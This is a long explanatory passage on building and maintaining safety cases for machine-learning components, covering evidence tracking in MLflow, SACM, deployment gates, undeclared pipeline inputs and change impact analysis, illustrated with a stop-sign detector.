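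Databricks, which sells a hosted version of MLflow, documents the same records in more detail. Its *Log Inputs* describes an optional tag for a dataset's purpose, with a value such as "training". An assurance team could use the tag to mark its hidden verification data, but a developer could put the same tag on data used for tuning.

Databricks' *Track and compare models using MLflow Logged Models* distinguishes training runs, which produce models, from evaluation runs, which produce metrics for an existing model. A claim about performance should cite an evaluation run. In a Databricks sample notebook, a developer tests a model, then tests it again in a new run on newer production data. The model then has two sets of results, so the safety case has to specify which data the requirement applies to.

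### What a safety case needs besides

A team can add the requirement, the ODD and the reason for choosing a metric to a run as free-text tags, but the tracker doesn't check that the requirement exists. Approval can also be recorded as a tag. MLflow suggests "validation_status:approved" for a model that is ready to deploy, but this tag doesn't show who approved the model, why, or for what use. Role-based access control can limit who may change these entries, but it requires a managed service such as Databricks.

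In argument templates that Adelard wrote for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) explain why the extra information matters. They split the step from a report to a claim into two smaller claims. The first is that the report appears to show what the main claim states, and the second is that the report is trustworthy. Trustworthiness covers whether the evidence is relevant and traceable, and a team can support it with competent people, a good process, configuration management and adequate security.

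In the example record, the 0.954 supports the first claim, while the hashes, commits and approval help to support the second. Evidence about trustworthiness has to be trustworthy too, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn that the argument can become "horribly recursive". They suggest arguing for trustworthiness once, in a separate top-level claim, when the same tools and procedures produce all the reports. For a pipeline, this would mean making one argument that the tracker is reliable, which could be cited for every test record.

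The choice of metric needs its own argument. When an engineer replaces the claim that a component has some property with the claim that it meets a set of requirements, the templates call for a side claim that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. For the stop-sign detector, the side claim would be that finding the sign in 95% of frames is enough for the car to stop in time, which no test run can establish, however well the tracker records the run.

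### The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel

A team could keep the whole record in a spreadsheet, but software can follow the links more easily if they have a standard form. The Object Management Group, which publishes software standards, developed the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) for this purpose. A metamodel defines which kinds of item a model may contain and how they may connect. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (Wei, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) covers version 2.0, released in 2018. Wei, Kelly and colleagues were principal contributors to SACM and describe themselves as the originators of GSN.

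An assurance case in SACM contains separate packages for the argument, the artefacts (the reports, files and activities behind the evidence) and the vocabulary. The example record might fit into it like this:

| Item in the record | SACM element |
|---|---|
| Verification report, issue 5 | Artifact |
| Test run | Activity |
| Method for calculating recall | Technique |
| Model file and verification data | Resource |
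| Approval of the report | Event |
| Assurance engineer | Participant |
| Solution Sn1 | ArtifactReference |
| Link from Sn1 to the claim | AssertedEvidence |
| G2.1 | Claim |

The ArtifactReference is SACM's main improvement over GSN. Wei and colleagues point out that neither GSN nor CAE has a built-in way to get from the description of the evidence to the actual file. In SACM, the reference leads to an Artifact, which links to the activity, the people and the files. An author can also attach an explanation to the link between evidence and claim, which is a natural place to say why the metric fits.

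The same method can be used at the start of the chain. In one example, "H1" in a claim about a hazard is a defined term. Its definition includes the location of the hazard log and a query that retrieves the entry for H1. Software can then check that the hazard is still in the log, whereas in a GSN diagram "H1" is only text.

SACM leaves it to the user to link an Artifact to a file. Wei and colleagues suggest adding a property called "URI" for the file's location, and their example points to a file on a local disk. A location does not identify the contents, because someone can save a new file under the same name. To detect such a change, a team would have to add the file's hash as another property, and its tools would have to check it. The links between artefacts are also generic. The same kind of link connects a test run to its model and to the engineer who carried it out, so the author has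 to add a property to distinguish them.

SACM 2.0 had no graphical notation of its own when Wei and colleagues wrote, and they call building a SACM model directly "tedious and error-prone". They recommend drawing the argument in GSN and converting it with software they provide. The conversion turns each solution into an ArtifactReference, but it can't add information missing from the diagram. If Sn1 contains only "Detector verification report, issue 5", someone still has to find the test run and the model file.

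### Building evidence in notebooks

Data scientists seldom use safety-case tools. Many work in Jupyter notebooks, which combine text, runnable code and its results. In *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) present pyAC, a framework that lets data scientists use such notebooks to produce evidence for assurance cases, which include safety cases.

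The framework has three kinds of element:

- A claim either lists the smaller claims that support it or refers to evidence. It can also contain context and assumptions.
- A measure is something a team can do to support a claim, such as looking for wrong labels.
- A blueprint is a notebook with step-by-step instructions and code for carrying out a measure.

When a data scientist runs a blueprint on a real model or dataset, the completed notebook becomes evidence. It stores the versions of the model and data, a justification for why the method suits the claim, and a conclusion about what the results contribute. The data scientist can export it to HTML or PDF for an assessor. The safety team can break the argument down in its own tool and use pyAC only for the evidence, or hand over a higher-level claim for the data scientists to break down in pyAC.

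The worked example concerns the quality of test data, which should be unseen during development, representative of the intended use and correctly labelled. To check the labels, Jöckel and colleagues use a blueprint on images of traffic signs. It applies confident learning, a statistical method for identifying labels that are probably wrong. A person then checks those labels and corrects any errors.

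The example shows how to trace a claim about labels to a notebook and back. It does not show how well the method works, because Jöckel and colleagues report no count of wrong labels, no scores before and after correction, and no trial with data scientists or assessors. They planned to connect pyAC to existing safety-case tools but had not yet done so.

Correcting test labels can also bias a score. Confident learning compares the labels with a model's predictions. If that model is the one under test, or a close relative, the method mostly flags images where the model and the label disagree. Suppose the stop-sign detector had missed 90 of the 2,000 signs and failed. The team checks those 90 and finds that ten of the frames contain no sign, which leaves 80 misses out of 1,990, and the detector passes. All ten corrections may be right, but nobody has looked for signs that both the annotator and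 the detector overlooked, and adding those would lower the score. An assessor would want the notebook to record how the team chose which labels to check, as well as which ones it changed.

### How links break

A link from a test result to a claim can become wrong if it identifies the model by a registry alias. In MLflow, a team can give the alias "champion" to the version in use and later move it to another version. This is convenient for deployment because software that loads "champion" automatically gets the new model. But if the alias moves from version 14 to version 15, a safety case that cites "champion" will attach version 14's test results to version 15. The safety case should cite the version number and the hash instead.

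The hash also distinguishes the original model from the lighter version that the team installs in the car in the AMLAS example, so the lighter version needs its own test run and record. A score may have no model attached, since MLflow can calculate metrics from a file of saved predictions without running a model. In that case, the record has to show which model produced the predictions.

A dataset can change while keeping the same name. A digest should reveal the change, but its coverage depends on the type of dataset. When a developer logs only a dataset's metadata, MLflow computes the digest from the name, source and column types, without examining the data. For datasets passed to its evaluation function, the MLflow source code hashes the column names, the number of rows, and the first five and last five rows. (A comment in the same file gives the number as 20.) In a test set of 2,000 rows,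 the other 1,990 can change without affecting this hash. If someone replaced ten difficult frames in the middle with easy ones, a detector's misses could drop from 90 to 80, allowing it to pass.

For ordinary datasets, MLflow computes the digest from the content, although its source code also lets users supply one by hand. If a camera-image dataset is stored as a table of file names and labels, the digest covers the table but not the pixels, so overwriting an image doesn't change the digest. A SHA-256 hash of an archive containing the images and labels avoids these problems.

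Selective reporting is harder to detect, because every item in the record can be accurate. Sample code from MLflow searches an experiment for the run with the best validation score and returns only that run. Developers often choose models this way, and it is harmless as long as the final test uses other data. Suppose a team tests 20 models on the verification data, and each model has a true recall just under 0.95 and about a 4% chance of passing. If the results were independent, there would be a 58% chance that at least one model passed. Models tested on the same images tend to fail together, which lowers this figure, but it would still be well above the 5% that a reader expects from a 95% bound. The record should list every run on the verification data, including the failures.

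A similar problem can arise within a single run. If a developer logs the same metric several times, a request for the run's data returns only the latest value, according to Databricks' documentation. If several values share the latest timestamp, it returns the largest, which is the best of them for recall but the worst for a miss rate.

A metric can also be calculated differently from its definition. The tracker stores "recall" as a name and a number, without the overlap threshold, the distance limit or which images the calculation excluded. For example, SMIRK's true-positive rate counted images without pedestrians in its denominator. The score may also cover only part of the test set. When data come from Spark, a system for processing large tables, MLflow's evaluation function uses only the first 10,000 rows and issues a warning. If a test set has 50,000 frames sorted by date, the score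 might cover only frames from the summer. Storing the detector's output for every frame lets a reviewer recalculate the metric from its definition and count the frames.

The example record gives 4 May for fixing the cut-off and 12 May for the test, and the confidence bound depends on the cut-off being fixed first. Databricks describes the start and end times of a run as "user-specified", so these times do not prove when a test took place. To establish the order, the assurance team could have the developers hand over the model file and cut-off before releasing any results to them, and log the handover in a system that the developers cannot edit.

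According to its documentation, MLflow automatically records the code commit for traces, which are logs of a program's individual steps, when the program runs from a Git repository. But if someone edits the evaluation script and runs it before committing the change, the recorded commit won't match the code that produced the score.

### Why the chain stops at the model file

In ordinary software, an engineer can trace a requirement, such as stopping for pedestrians, to particular functions, and a reviewer can read them. In a neural network, nobody assigns groups of weights to requirements. Training adjusts the weights together to reduce errors across all the examples, and a single weight can affect the response to pedestrians, shadows and lamp posts.

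In the collection edited by Antoniol and colleagues, Markus Borg, Cristofer Englund and Boris Durán asked where the trace from a safety requirement should end if certification is to be possible. They proposed three alternatives: a "safety cage" around the network, a model of the network that people can interpret, or the examples used to train and test it. Their paper is a short research plan and does not choose between them.

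A safety cage is a separate component that limits what the network can do, for instance by rejecting inputs unlike the training data. Engineers can write separate requirements and tests for it. However, the cage does not show that the network finds enough pedestrians, and it can introduce failures, as SMIRK's anomaly detector did with the road worker.

An interpretable model would let reviewers read an approximation of the network's rules, but it would help explain the network's failures only if the two agree on the inputs where the network fails. Suppose a simple model agrees with the stop-sign detector on 97% of the 2,000 frames in the example record. The 60 frames where they differ could all be among the 76 where the detector misses the sign. The simple model would then miss only 16 signs, and a reviewer who studied it would learn little about most of the detector's failures.

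Training examples are the easiest evidence to link to a safety requirement, since a team can hash the dataset and count the images of pedestrians. This link supports a claim that the data are adequate. A claim about the network's performance still needs a test, because a network trained on a million pedestrians can fail to detect a new one.

Later work, including SMIRK, mostly combines links to data with tests of the whole model. Bloomfield and colleagues say it may be very difficult to trace a requirement to anything more specific than an entire network or a broad set of training data. If several networks work together, the requirement may trace to all of them.

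This creates extra work when the system changes. Elsewhere in the collection edited by Antoniol and colleagues, Sahar Kokaly describes ways to reduce the work of revising a safety case after such a change. One is to make the trace links more specific. Another is to note on each link which changes matter, so that renaming a component does not trigger a revision. Both can work for the documents, data and code around a network. Within the network, however, a change to the weights can affect any output, and every ML safety requirement traces to the same file. When version 15 replaces version 14, the team therefore has to repeat the tests for every ML safety requirement, even if it retrained the model only to improve its performance in rain.

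## Turning requirements into automatic checks in the pipeline

When version 15 of the stop-sign detector replaces version 14, somebody has to compare a new set of test results with the safety case. A team that retrains weekly cannot do this by hand for long. A deployment gate automates this comparison and blocks a model's release when a condition fails. To build one, the team has to rewrite each claim in the safety case as a condition that a program can evaluate.

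### From a claim to a condition

The claim in the example record was that version 14 meets the 95% recall requirement on dry roads in daylight. The number itself is easy to check, by calculating the lower confidence bound and comparing it with 0.95. It is harder to check that the number belongs to the model about to go into the car. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, list six conditions that a stored result must meet before a gate may rely on it. This pseudocode applies them to the detector:

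```
function recall_status(found, total):
    bound = BETA.INV(0.05, found, total - found + 1)
    return PASS if bound >= 0.95 else FAIL

function gate(candidate, policy, results, now):
    if candidate.policy_hash != hash(policy): return HOLD
    for check in policy.required_checks(candidate):
        r = results.get(check)
        if r is missing:                                 return HOLD
        if signer(r) not in check.allowed_signers:       return HOLD
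        if r.check_hash != hash(check):                  return HOLD
        if r.context_hash != hash(candidate.context):    return HOLD
        if r.input_hashes != candidate.hashes(check.inputs): return HOLD
        if now > r.time + check.max_age:                 return HOLD
        if r.status != PASS:                             return HOLD
    return RELEASE
```

The policy lists the required checks and, for each one, its inputs, the maximum age of a result and the people or programs allowed to sign it. The context is the intended use, including the operational design domain (ODD). For the recall check, the inputs are the model file, the verification data, the evaluation code and the detector's cut-off. If any of these has changed since the test, its hash no longer matches and the gate holds the release. This gate would have held the model retrained in February in the earlier example,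 which was still supported by a January report of 96% recall.

A missing test result counts as a failure, so the gate "fails closed" and blocks the new model. The old model then stays in the car, which is safe only if that model is still acceptable. If version 15 corrects a dangerous fault in version 14, the car keeps the fault for as long as the gate blocks version 15.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tested their gate on nine releases that should be blocked. In one, the model's developers had signed their own robustness result. In another, someone had edited a failed privacy test into a pass. A simple gate, which releases a model if all scheduled tests have passed, stopped one of the nine. A gate that also verified signatures, but not who had signed or which data the test had used, stopped three, and the full gate stopped eight.

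None of the checks caught the ninth. The team had changed the definition of the groups compared in a fairness test but had never listed that definition as an input to the test, so the old result still matched every listed input.

### Inputs that nobody declared

To find out how common such omissions are, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 code changes from 714 public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC). This tool reruns a pipeline step only when one of the step's declared inputs changes, which avoided 83.4% of the work of rerunning everything. But after 3.3% of the changes, DVC reused at least one result even though the code or configuration behind it had changed. This happened at least once in 31% of the projects. Evaluation steps, which produce the evidence, had the highest rate of outdated results, at 4.9% of those reused.

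Most of these lapses were probably harmless. In a manual check of 40 cases, 36 involved a real undeclared input, but the change was likely to alter the result in only 14. That suggests that about 1.2% of all changes may have affected results. The estimate relies on reading the code, because only three of 40 attempted reruns gave a usable comparison. Developers of public projects may also be less careful than makers of safety-critical products.

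One of the projects, though, is the pipeline that the assessor's office of Cook County, Illinois, uses to estimate home values. In January 2024 the office changed one line in the script that calculates how evenly the pipeline assesses different properties. The office had not declared the script as an input, so DVC would have kept the old statistics. The replay found outdated results after 83 of 264 changes. In August 2024 the office declared its scripts as inputs, and the replay found no outdated results after any of the next 141 changes.

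The fix adds little work where software can trace the code that each step imports. Adding those files to the declared inputs cut the share of changes with outdated results from 3.3% to 0.4% and still avoided 81.6% of the work. For the stop-sign detector, the declared inputs should include every file that the evaluation script loads. Otherwise somebody could lower the overlap required for a correct detection, and the gate would keep accepting a score calculated with the old threshold.

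### Release, hold or roll back

Some gates have more than two outcomes. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes one for a marketing chatbot. It promotes a new version that meets all five thresholds and holds one that narrowly misses a threshold for human review. It rejects a version that falls below 70% of any threshold, an outcome called "rollback".

The printed pseudocode for this gate handles response time incorrectly. Higher values are better for four of the five measures, such as the share of safety tests passed, which must be at least 95%. The fifth is response time, which must stay under 15,000 milliseconds. The pseudocode rejects any version with a value below 70% of the threshold on any of the five measures, so a response time of 8,000 milliseconds leads to a rollback. Applied to the 38 published test runs, it would reject ten, hold 28 and promote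 none. The gate that Maiorano's team used promoted 36 and rejected two, so it must have handled response time correctly. A condition has to record which side of the threshold is acceptable, as the requirement template of Shahbeigi and colleagues does in its "relation" field.

The 70% rule also does not suit every measure. For the safety tests, 70% of the threshold is 66.5%, so the gate would merely hold a version that failed 30% of them. For a detector in a car, a recall of 0.70 would get the same result as a recall of 0.94.

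Both rejections came in the first two runs, when only half of the answers that needed a source cited one. The later runs therefore provide little evidence of how well the gate detects other faults. Maiorano also asked two people to judge 60 responses without seeing the automatic verdicts. They agreed with the system in 67% and 63% of cases, little or no better than chance given the mix of verdicts. Agreement was low partly because 16 of the 20 responses the system failed were too slow, which a reader cannot see from the text. But a second language model, used as a judge, rejected nine of the 40 responses that had passed, for faults such as invented product features.

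### Tagging evidence so that a query can find it

A gate checks one model, but engineers also need to know which parts of the safety case a change affects, including changes outside the model. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng et al., 2022) proposes a method for this and demonstrates it on a factory vehicle that uses a camera for emergency braking. The method turns each piece of evidence into a metric or a logical formula and attaches semantic tags, which label what a part of the argument is about. When something changes, an engineer queries the database that holds the argument, and the tool marks the invalidated evidence in red.

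An invented factory shows why both formulas and tags are useful. Suppose the safety case contains two pieces of evidence:

- E1, a formula: for every listed lighting level *l* and floor type *f*, the test set has at least 50 images, or count(l, f) ≥ 50.
- E2, a metric: the lower bound on recall for workers is at least 0.93.

E1 covers 12 combinations of three lighting levels and four floor types. The factory then introduces a night shift with dim lighting. When an engineer adds "dim" to the list of lighting levels, the number of combinations rises to 16. The four new combinations have no images, so the query marks E1 red even though the model and the data have not changed.

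E2 is still true of the old images, so evaluating its condition again reveals nothing. A search for evidence that the night shift might affect will find E2 only if it has a tag such as "lighting". If the author forgot the tag, the search misses E2 and its check still passes. Tags are another list of dependencies that people have to keep complete, like the declared inputs in DVC.

Changes differ greatly in how much work they cause, so Cheng and colleagues distinguish three levels of response. In the invented factory, repainting a floor in a listed colour might require only a repeated test. Letting visitors with children into the hall could require a new hazard analysis, because no condition in the safety case mentions children and the query would find nothing to mark. The query marks in red only written conditions that fail, so engineers still have to look for missing ones. It is a separate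 problem to work out how far a failed condition at the bottom of the argument affects the claims above it.

### Checking the argument against the hazard list

Software can easily find some missing parts of an argument if the safety case and the engineering documents are linked. In *Checkable Safety Cases* (2020), Cârlan, Petrișor and colleagues replace some of the free text in GSN with specialised nodes. A "requirement satisfaction" goal, for instance, points to one entry in the requirements model, and a strategy that argues over all the requirements points to the whole list. The FASTEN.Safe tool can then compare the argument with those models after each change.

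The example is a car that drives itself through city intersections. One of its safety goals, SG02, is to detect road users and the shape of the road. The Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) is a grade from A to D for how rigorous the safety work must be.

| Change | Warning |
|---|---|
| An engineer deletes the requirement to detect potholes and small objects | A goal points to a requirement that no longer exists |
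| An engineer adds a requirement to use cameras at short range | No goal argues that the car meets it |
| A requirement in the list does not trace to SG02 | It cannot support the argument for SG02 |
| New requirements have the wrong combination of ASIL grades | The grades do not add up to the one for SG02 |
| "Medium range" becomes "long range" in a requirement | The old verification result is out of date |

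Cârlan and colleagues name seven kinds of consistency, including whether the argument still fits the operational design domain (ODD). They automated five checks and left the ODD check for later, although a change of ODD can affect the whole argument.

The pothole example also shows how restoring consistency can weaken a safety argument. The engineers deleted the requirement because detecting potholes and small objects hurt the system's performance. The tool reports the broken link, and the quickest way to clear the warning is to delete the goal as well. The diagram and the requirements then agree, but the safety case no longer includes the claim that the car detects potholes. Whether that is acceptable depends on the hazard analysis, so the engineer should review that analysis before anyone repairs the link.

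The method assumes that a company keeps its hazards, requirements and designs as structured models in connected tools. Cârlan and colleagues acknowledge that many companies keep them as plain text in separate tools. They expect their method to give more precise warnings than a tool that flags everything linked to a change, but they don't report how many warnings were missed or needless. The verification in their example checks a design model exactly, whereas an ML test gives a score with a margin of error. *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (Cârlan, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2022) later extended the approach to the datasets and performance requirements of a pedestrian detector.

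Software can also rewrite the argument. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) presents a plugin that regenerates a GSN argument when the verification results change, with a nuclear-site inspection robot as the example. The regenerated diagram always matches the latest results, but the reviewer has to check that it still argues for the same claim.

### A machine-readable claim in six parts

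Cheng's and Cârlan's methods start from an existing safety case. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026), starts from the pipeline, and proposes building the safety case out of small records that software creates and combines. The method is called the Composable Assurance Framework. Each record, a "formal safety assertion", has six parts. Zhao's example is an image classifier under attack by AutoAttack, a program that alters images to cause errors:

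| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Property identifier | Robustness to a named type of attack |
| Description | The same property in words, for a human reader |
| Metric | Accuracy under AutoAttack at strength 0.5 |
| Value | 0.85 |
| Evidence | Hash of the model file and location of the test log |
| Context | Network type, dataset name and software version |

The hash ties the value to one model, as in the example record for the stop-sign detector. But the record has no field for the hazard, the threshold or the number of test images, so a gate could not calculate a lower bound from it. Zhao suggests later versions could store a confidence interval as the value.

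The framework has three rules for deriving new assertions from old ones. Propagation carries a property through a step such as training or merging data. Aggregation combines the same property of several parts, such as two models that vote. Dependency makes one assertion valid only if others are. All three reduce the testing needed, so the derived values need to be right.

### Testing the three rules

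Zhao demonstrates propagation on a chatbot that looks up its answers in a collection of documents. The collection has 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 0.95. The team adds 2,000 documents from a less reliable source, with an accuracy of 0.80. The rule weights each accuracy by the number of documents:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

This is correct as an average over documents, but users do not pick documents at random. Suppose the new documents are all about medicines. If half of the questions concern medicines, the average accuracy of the documents behind the answers is 0.875, and for questions about medicines it is 0.80. A gate with a threshold of 0.90 would still release the collection, because it checks the average over documents. A separate condition for each topic would block the release, for the same reason that a detector needs a separate threshold for rain.

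The accuracy of the documents also does not predict the accuracy of the chatbot. In the case study, the documents are only 92% accurate, but the finished chatbot starts with a factual error rate of 2%. Zhao recognises that some properties change in kind during a step. A yes-or-no check may find no personal data in a dataset, but the model trained on it needs a measured score for how well it resists attempts to extract training data. For such a property, the team can use propagation to identify the new test but still has to run it.

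To aggregate robustness scores, Zhao gives a pair of models scoring 0.8 and 0.6 the lower score, 0.6, and calls this conservative, but a system that needs both models to agree can score lower. The first model fails on 20% of inputs and the second on 40%. If they never fail on the same input, at least one fails on 60% of inputs, so the system is right on only 40%. In general, the share of inputs on which two models with scores *a* and *b* are both right is at least *a* + *b* − 1, or zero if that is negative.

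A majority vote can be less accurate than any of the models voting. If three models are each right on 60% of inputs, all three could be right on the same 40%, with only one right on each of the remaining inputs. The majority would then be right on only 40%. Real ensembles usually do better than this worst case, but a pipeline gate needs either the worst-case figure or a test of the ensemble, preferably the test if the pipeline can run it automatically.

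Zhao writes the case study's dependency rule for truthfulness as an implication: if the assertion that the chatbot is truthful is valid, then the accuracy of its documents and the recall of its search are verified. This makes the two conditions necessary, but the code for the gate treats them as sufficient and accepts the chatbot as truthful once both hold. A chatbot with accurate documents and a good search could still invent details when it writes the answer.

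To use the rule in the gate's direction, someone would have to argue that the two conditions are enough. A reviewer questioned the same step from sub-goals to goal in the first stop-sign diagram, and writing it as code does not show that the step is justified. Dependency rules work well for simple preconditions. For example, under one rule, a performance result counts only if training finished properly, which the pipeline checks by requiring a validation loss below 0.05 for the last ten passes through the data.

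### From a live error rate to a rollback

The framework keeps adding assertions after release. In the case study, a monitoring service automatically checks a sample of the chatbot's answers. After several weeks, the error rate in a sample of 1,000 has risen from 2% to 5%. The policy requires the rate to stay below 3%, so the system alerts the engineers. Because the rate also exceeds a second limit of 4%, the system automatically reinstalls the previous version.

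Fifty errors in 1,000 answers are strong evidence that the true error rate is above 3%, but not quite enough to establish that it is above 4%, since the 95% lower bound is about 3.9%. For a safety function, it makes sense to act anyway. Before release, the model must be shown to be safe, and a monitor that triggered only on proof of danger would reverse that burden of proof.

The check can also raise false alerts. A chatbot with a true error rate of 2% will produce 30 or more errors in about one sample in 50. With one sample a day, this check alone will raise about seven false alerts a year. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, reports that badly calibrated monitors can generate so many alarms that teams ignore them or switch them off.

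A rollback may also fail to help. Zhao's likely explanation for the rise is that users have begun to ask about topics the documents cover poorly. The previous version would face the same questions, probably with no better documents. Rolling back is a good response to a fault in the new version, but if the inputs have changed, the old version's test results are out of date too. For the stop-sign detector, both versions would fail on a new sign design, and a safer response would be to restrict where the car drives.

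According to its abstract, Zhao's paper demonstrates the framework blocking releases that break the policy. The case study shows an alert and a rollback, but no blocked release. It also includes no comparison with a team working without the framework, so the framework's benefit is unmeasured.

### When a passed gate stands in for the argument

A gate checks only the conditions people gave it, but a pass is easy to mistake for a finding that the system is safe. SMIRK passed its test for repeated misses only because the test was looser than the requirement. A gate using that test would have released SMIRK every time, with correct hashes and valid signatures. A gate using the lane-centring threshold of 0.889 would have the same problem, because the threshold's derivation has a gap that test results cannot fill.

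Zhao responds by making human judgement one of the conditions. An expert-signed attestation is a digitally signed review that acts as a node in the safety case. The policy might require both a harmlessness score above 0.98 and an approved ethical review, and the gate stays closed without the signature. For the stop-sign detector, an independent safety engineer could sign a statement that a recall of 95% is enough for the car to stop in time.

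If an engineer has to approve every model, weekly retraining means 52 reviews a year, and the later ones may get little attention. It is more practical for the engineer to approve the safety argument, the test thresholds and the operational design domain (ODD), because that approval can remain in force while new models pass the tests. The gate can store hashes of those documents with the approval and require a new review when one of them changes. An expiry date on the approval also forces a periodic review, which can catch changes that the documents don't record.

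The software can confirm that the right person signed the right version, but not that the person found the errors in it. Nirujan and colleagues point out that expert review is costly and that reviewers differ in what they consider an acceptable risk. They call for selective oversight, in which people concentrate on the cases that automatic checks cannot settle. An attestation should therefore name the question the expert answered, such as whether the two conditions for truthfulness are sufficient, so that a later reviewer can disagree with the answer.

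### How much of this is in use

Nirujan and colleagues found many designs for such gates. Several translate rules into code that a policy program evaluates at each stage of the pipeline, and some apply stricter checks to riskier models. Proposals for railways and aviation let monitoring results trigger a new safety evaluation. Many of the studies offer an architecture or a prototype, but fewer follow one through long-term use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, a typical case, links safety claims to live metrics and tries this on a government system for evaluating tenders, but leaves open how to scale up safety cases that keep changing.

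Public code suggests that practice is well behind the proposals. Zampetti, Stocchetti and colleagues (2026), in *How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?*, examined 969 projects that depend on at least one of eight common pipeline tools. (The review's figure of 53,925 is the count before they filtered out tutorials and little-known projects.) Only 24 ran such a tool in GitHub's automated workflows for testing and releasing software. Of the 400 projects whose code used MLflow, 189 used it for training models and nine for validating them.

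These figures do not cover private pipelines, and a team can write a gate in a few lines without any of the eight tools. But a gate can only check metrics that have been recorded. According to the review, a study of 85 open-source projects by Foalem and colleagues found that developers mostly log training metrics and rarely log performance for subgroups. Without subgroup figures, a gate could check overall recall but not recall in rain.

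## How a missed threshold travels up the argument

When a deployment gate holds a model because a test missed its threshold, engineers must work out which claims in the safety case the result affects. A failed recall test might affect one claim about driving in rain, or it might leave the whole car without a safety argument. Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* set out a method for tracing such effects in the late 1990s. Rolls-Royce funded the work, and its safety engineers had trouble seeing the indirect effects of a change because safety cases were mostly long text documents that left assumptions unstated. The method traces effects along the links in a GSN diagram, and it applies to a model's test report as it does to any other evidence.

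### Five steps in two phases

Engineers use the damage phase (steps 1 to 3) to find out how a change affects the argument, and the recovery phase (steps 4 and 5) to repair the argument.

1. Recognise the challenge. An argument starts from requirements, evidence and context, and all of these can change after approval. A regulator may add a rule after an accident, or operating data may contradict a predicted failure rate.
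2. Express the challenge in GSN. The engineer finds the element that the change affects and draws a cross over it.
3. Trace the impact. The engineer follows the links from that element to find the claims that may have lost support.
4. Choose a recovery action. The engineer can weaken a requirement, restrict the context, find more evidence or change the design. For a model, changing the design includes retraining.
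5. Repair the argument. The engineer starts with the highest damaged claim, decides whether to restate it, and works down to the evidence.

A fix can make another claim in the argument false, so the engineer has to take it through the same steps. For example, lowering the stop-sign detector's cut-off may restore its recall but cause so many false alarms that the claim about them no longer holds.

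Newer standards divide the work in the same way. According to Cârlan, Gallina and Soima (2021), ISO 26262 and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, call for an impact analysis and then an update of the safety case.

### What a challenge can affect

The rules for step 3 depend on the kind of element. The examples use the small safety case for the stop-sign detector, in which G1 is the top goal, G2 requires 95% recall, and context C1 describes the ODD.

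| Challenged element | What the challenge may affect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Solution | The goals that cite it and the goals above them | The test report for G2 contains an error |
| Goal or strategy | The goals above it, the elements that support it, and its link to its context | The recall required in G2 rises to 99% |
| Context or assumption | The goal or strategy that refers to it, everything beneath that element, and whatever those elements support | The ODD in C1 now includes rainy roads |

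A changed goal affects the elements beneath it because they supported the old wording. If G2 now requires 99%, a report with a lower bound of 95.4% is still accurate but no longer sufficient.

Changing a context has wider effects because every goal beneath it inherits the change. If C1 expands to include rainy roads, G2 and G3 must also hold in rain, and tests on dry roads no longer cover them. Kelly and McDermid applied the same rule to justifications, but the Assurance Case Working Group now treats a justification as local, so a challenge to one does not affect the goals beneath.

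These rules mark possible damage, which an engineer has to confirm. Suppose the team raises the top speed in C1. The rules mark the entire argument, because everything is beneath G1. The 80 metres in G2 may be too short at the new speed, but the false alarm rate in G3 may be unaffected. The diagram shows that G3 inherits C1, but not whether speed matters to G3. Kelly and McDermid advise engineers to write down their reasons whenever they decide that a marked element is unaffected, because a wrong decision hides all the damage above that element.

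Later tools have not removed this work. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) notes that a method by Annable and colleagues still relies on manual inspection to eliminate false alarms. For changes in a model's input space, the 2022 method of Carlan and colleagues helps engineers more because it also recommends how to respond.

### The reactor-trip example

Kelly and McDermid demonstrate the method on a trip system, which shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The safety case claims that the system responds in less than five seconds. Analysis of the program code gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the longest response in timing tests was 2.4 seconds.

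After the safety case has been accepted, engineers discover a flaw in the analysis tool and draw a cross over the analysis results. The flaw weakens the claim that the analysis found the slowest path through the code, then the claim of 2.7 seconds, and possibly the five-second claim. The effect goes no further, because the tests did not use the faulty tool and their result is 2.6 seconds below the limit.

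The engineers could accept the weaker argument, postpone the repair or build a different argument. Kelly and McDermid recommend repeating the analysis with a corrected tool, since only the tool was at fault. The new analysis still relies on the assumption that the timings of individual instructions are right, so the engineers have to preserve it. If the new worst case is 2.9 seconds, they restate the 2.7-second claim, cite the new results and leave the five-second claim unchanged.

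The timing tests are weaker evidence than the gap between 2.4 seconds and the five-second limit suggests. They show the longest response that occurred, which may be shorter than the longest possible. If the analysis was right about 2.7 seconds, the tests had never exercised the slowest path. They can support the claim alone mainly because the true worst case would have to be more than twice the longest measured time to exceed five seconds. If the limit were 2.5 seconds, the measured times would still be within it, but they would give little assurance that the worst case was too.

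### Safety margins

A safety margin is the amount by which a supporting result exceeds what the claim above it needs. Kelly and McDermid compare it to a car's crumple zone. In their example, a hazard must occur less than once in a million years, and the estimate from a fault tree (a diagram of how component failures combine) is less than once in ten million years. If operating experience showed that the hazard was five times as likely as estimated, the claim would still hold.

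Pai's warning system for taxiing aircraft has such a margin between the model and the system. The model may miss a sign in at most 10% of images, but the budget for missed signs would allow about 12.4% if errors on successive images were independent. Suppose a test of a retrained model shows only that it misses fewer than 11%. The model fails its ML safety requirement, but the probability of missing a whole sign is at most about 9 × 10⁻⁵, less than half the budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴, so the test can still support the claim about the warning system. At 13%, that probability would be 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, and the test would no longer support that claim.

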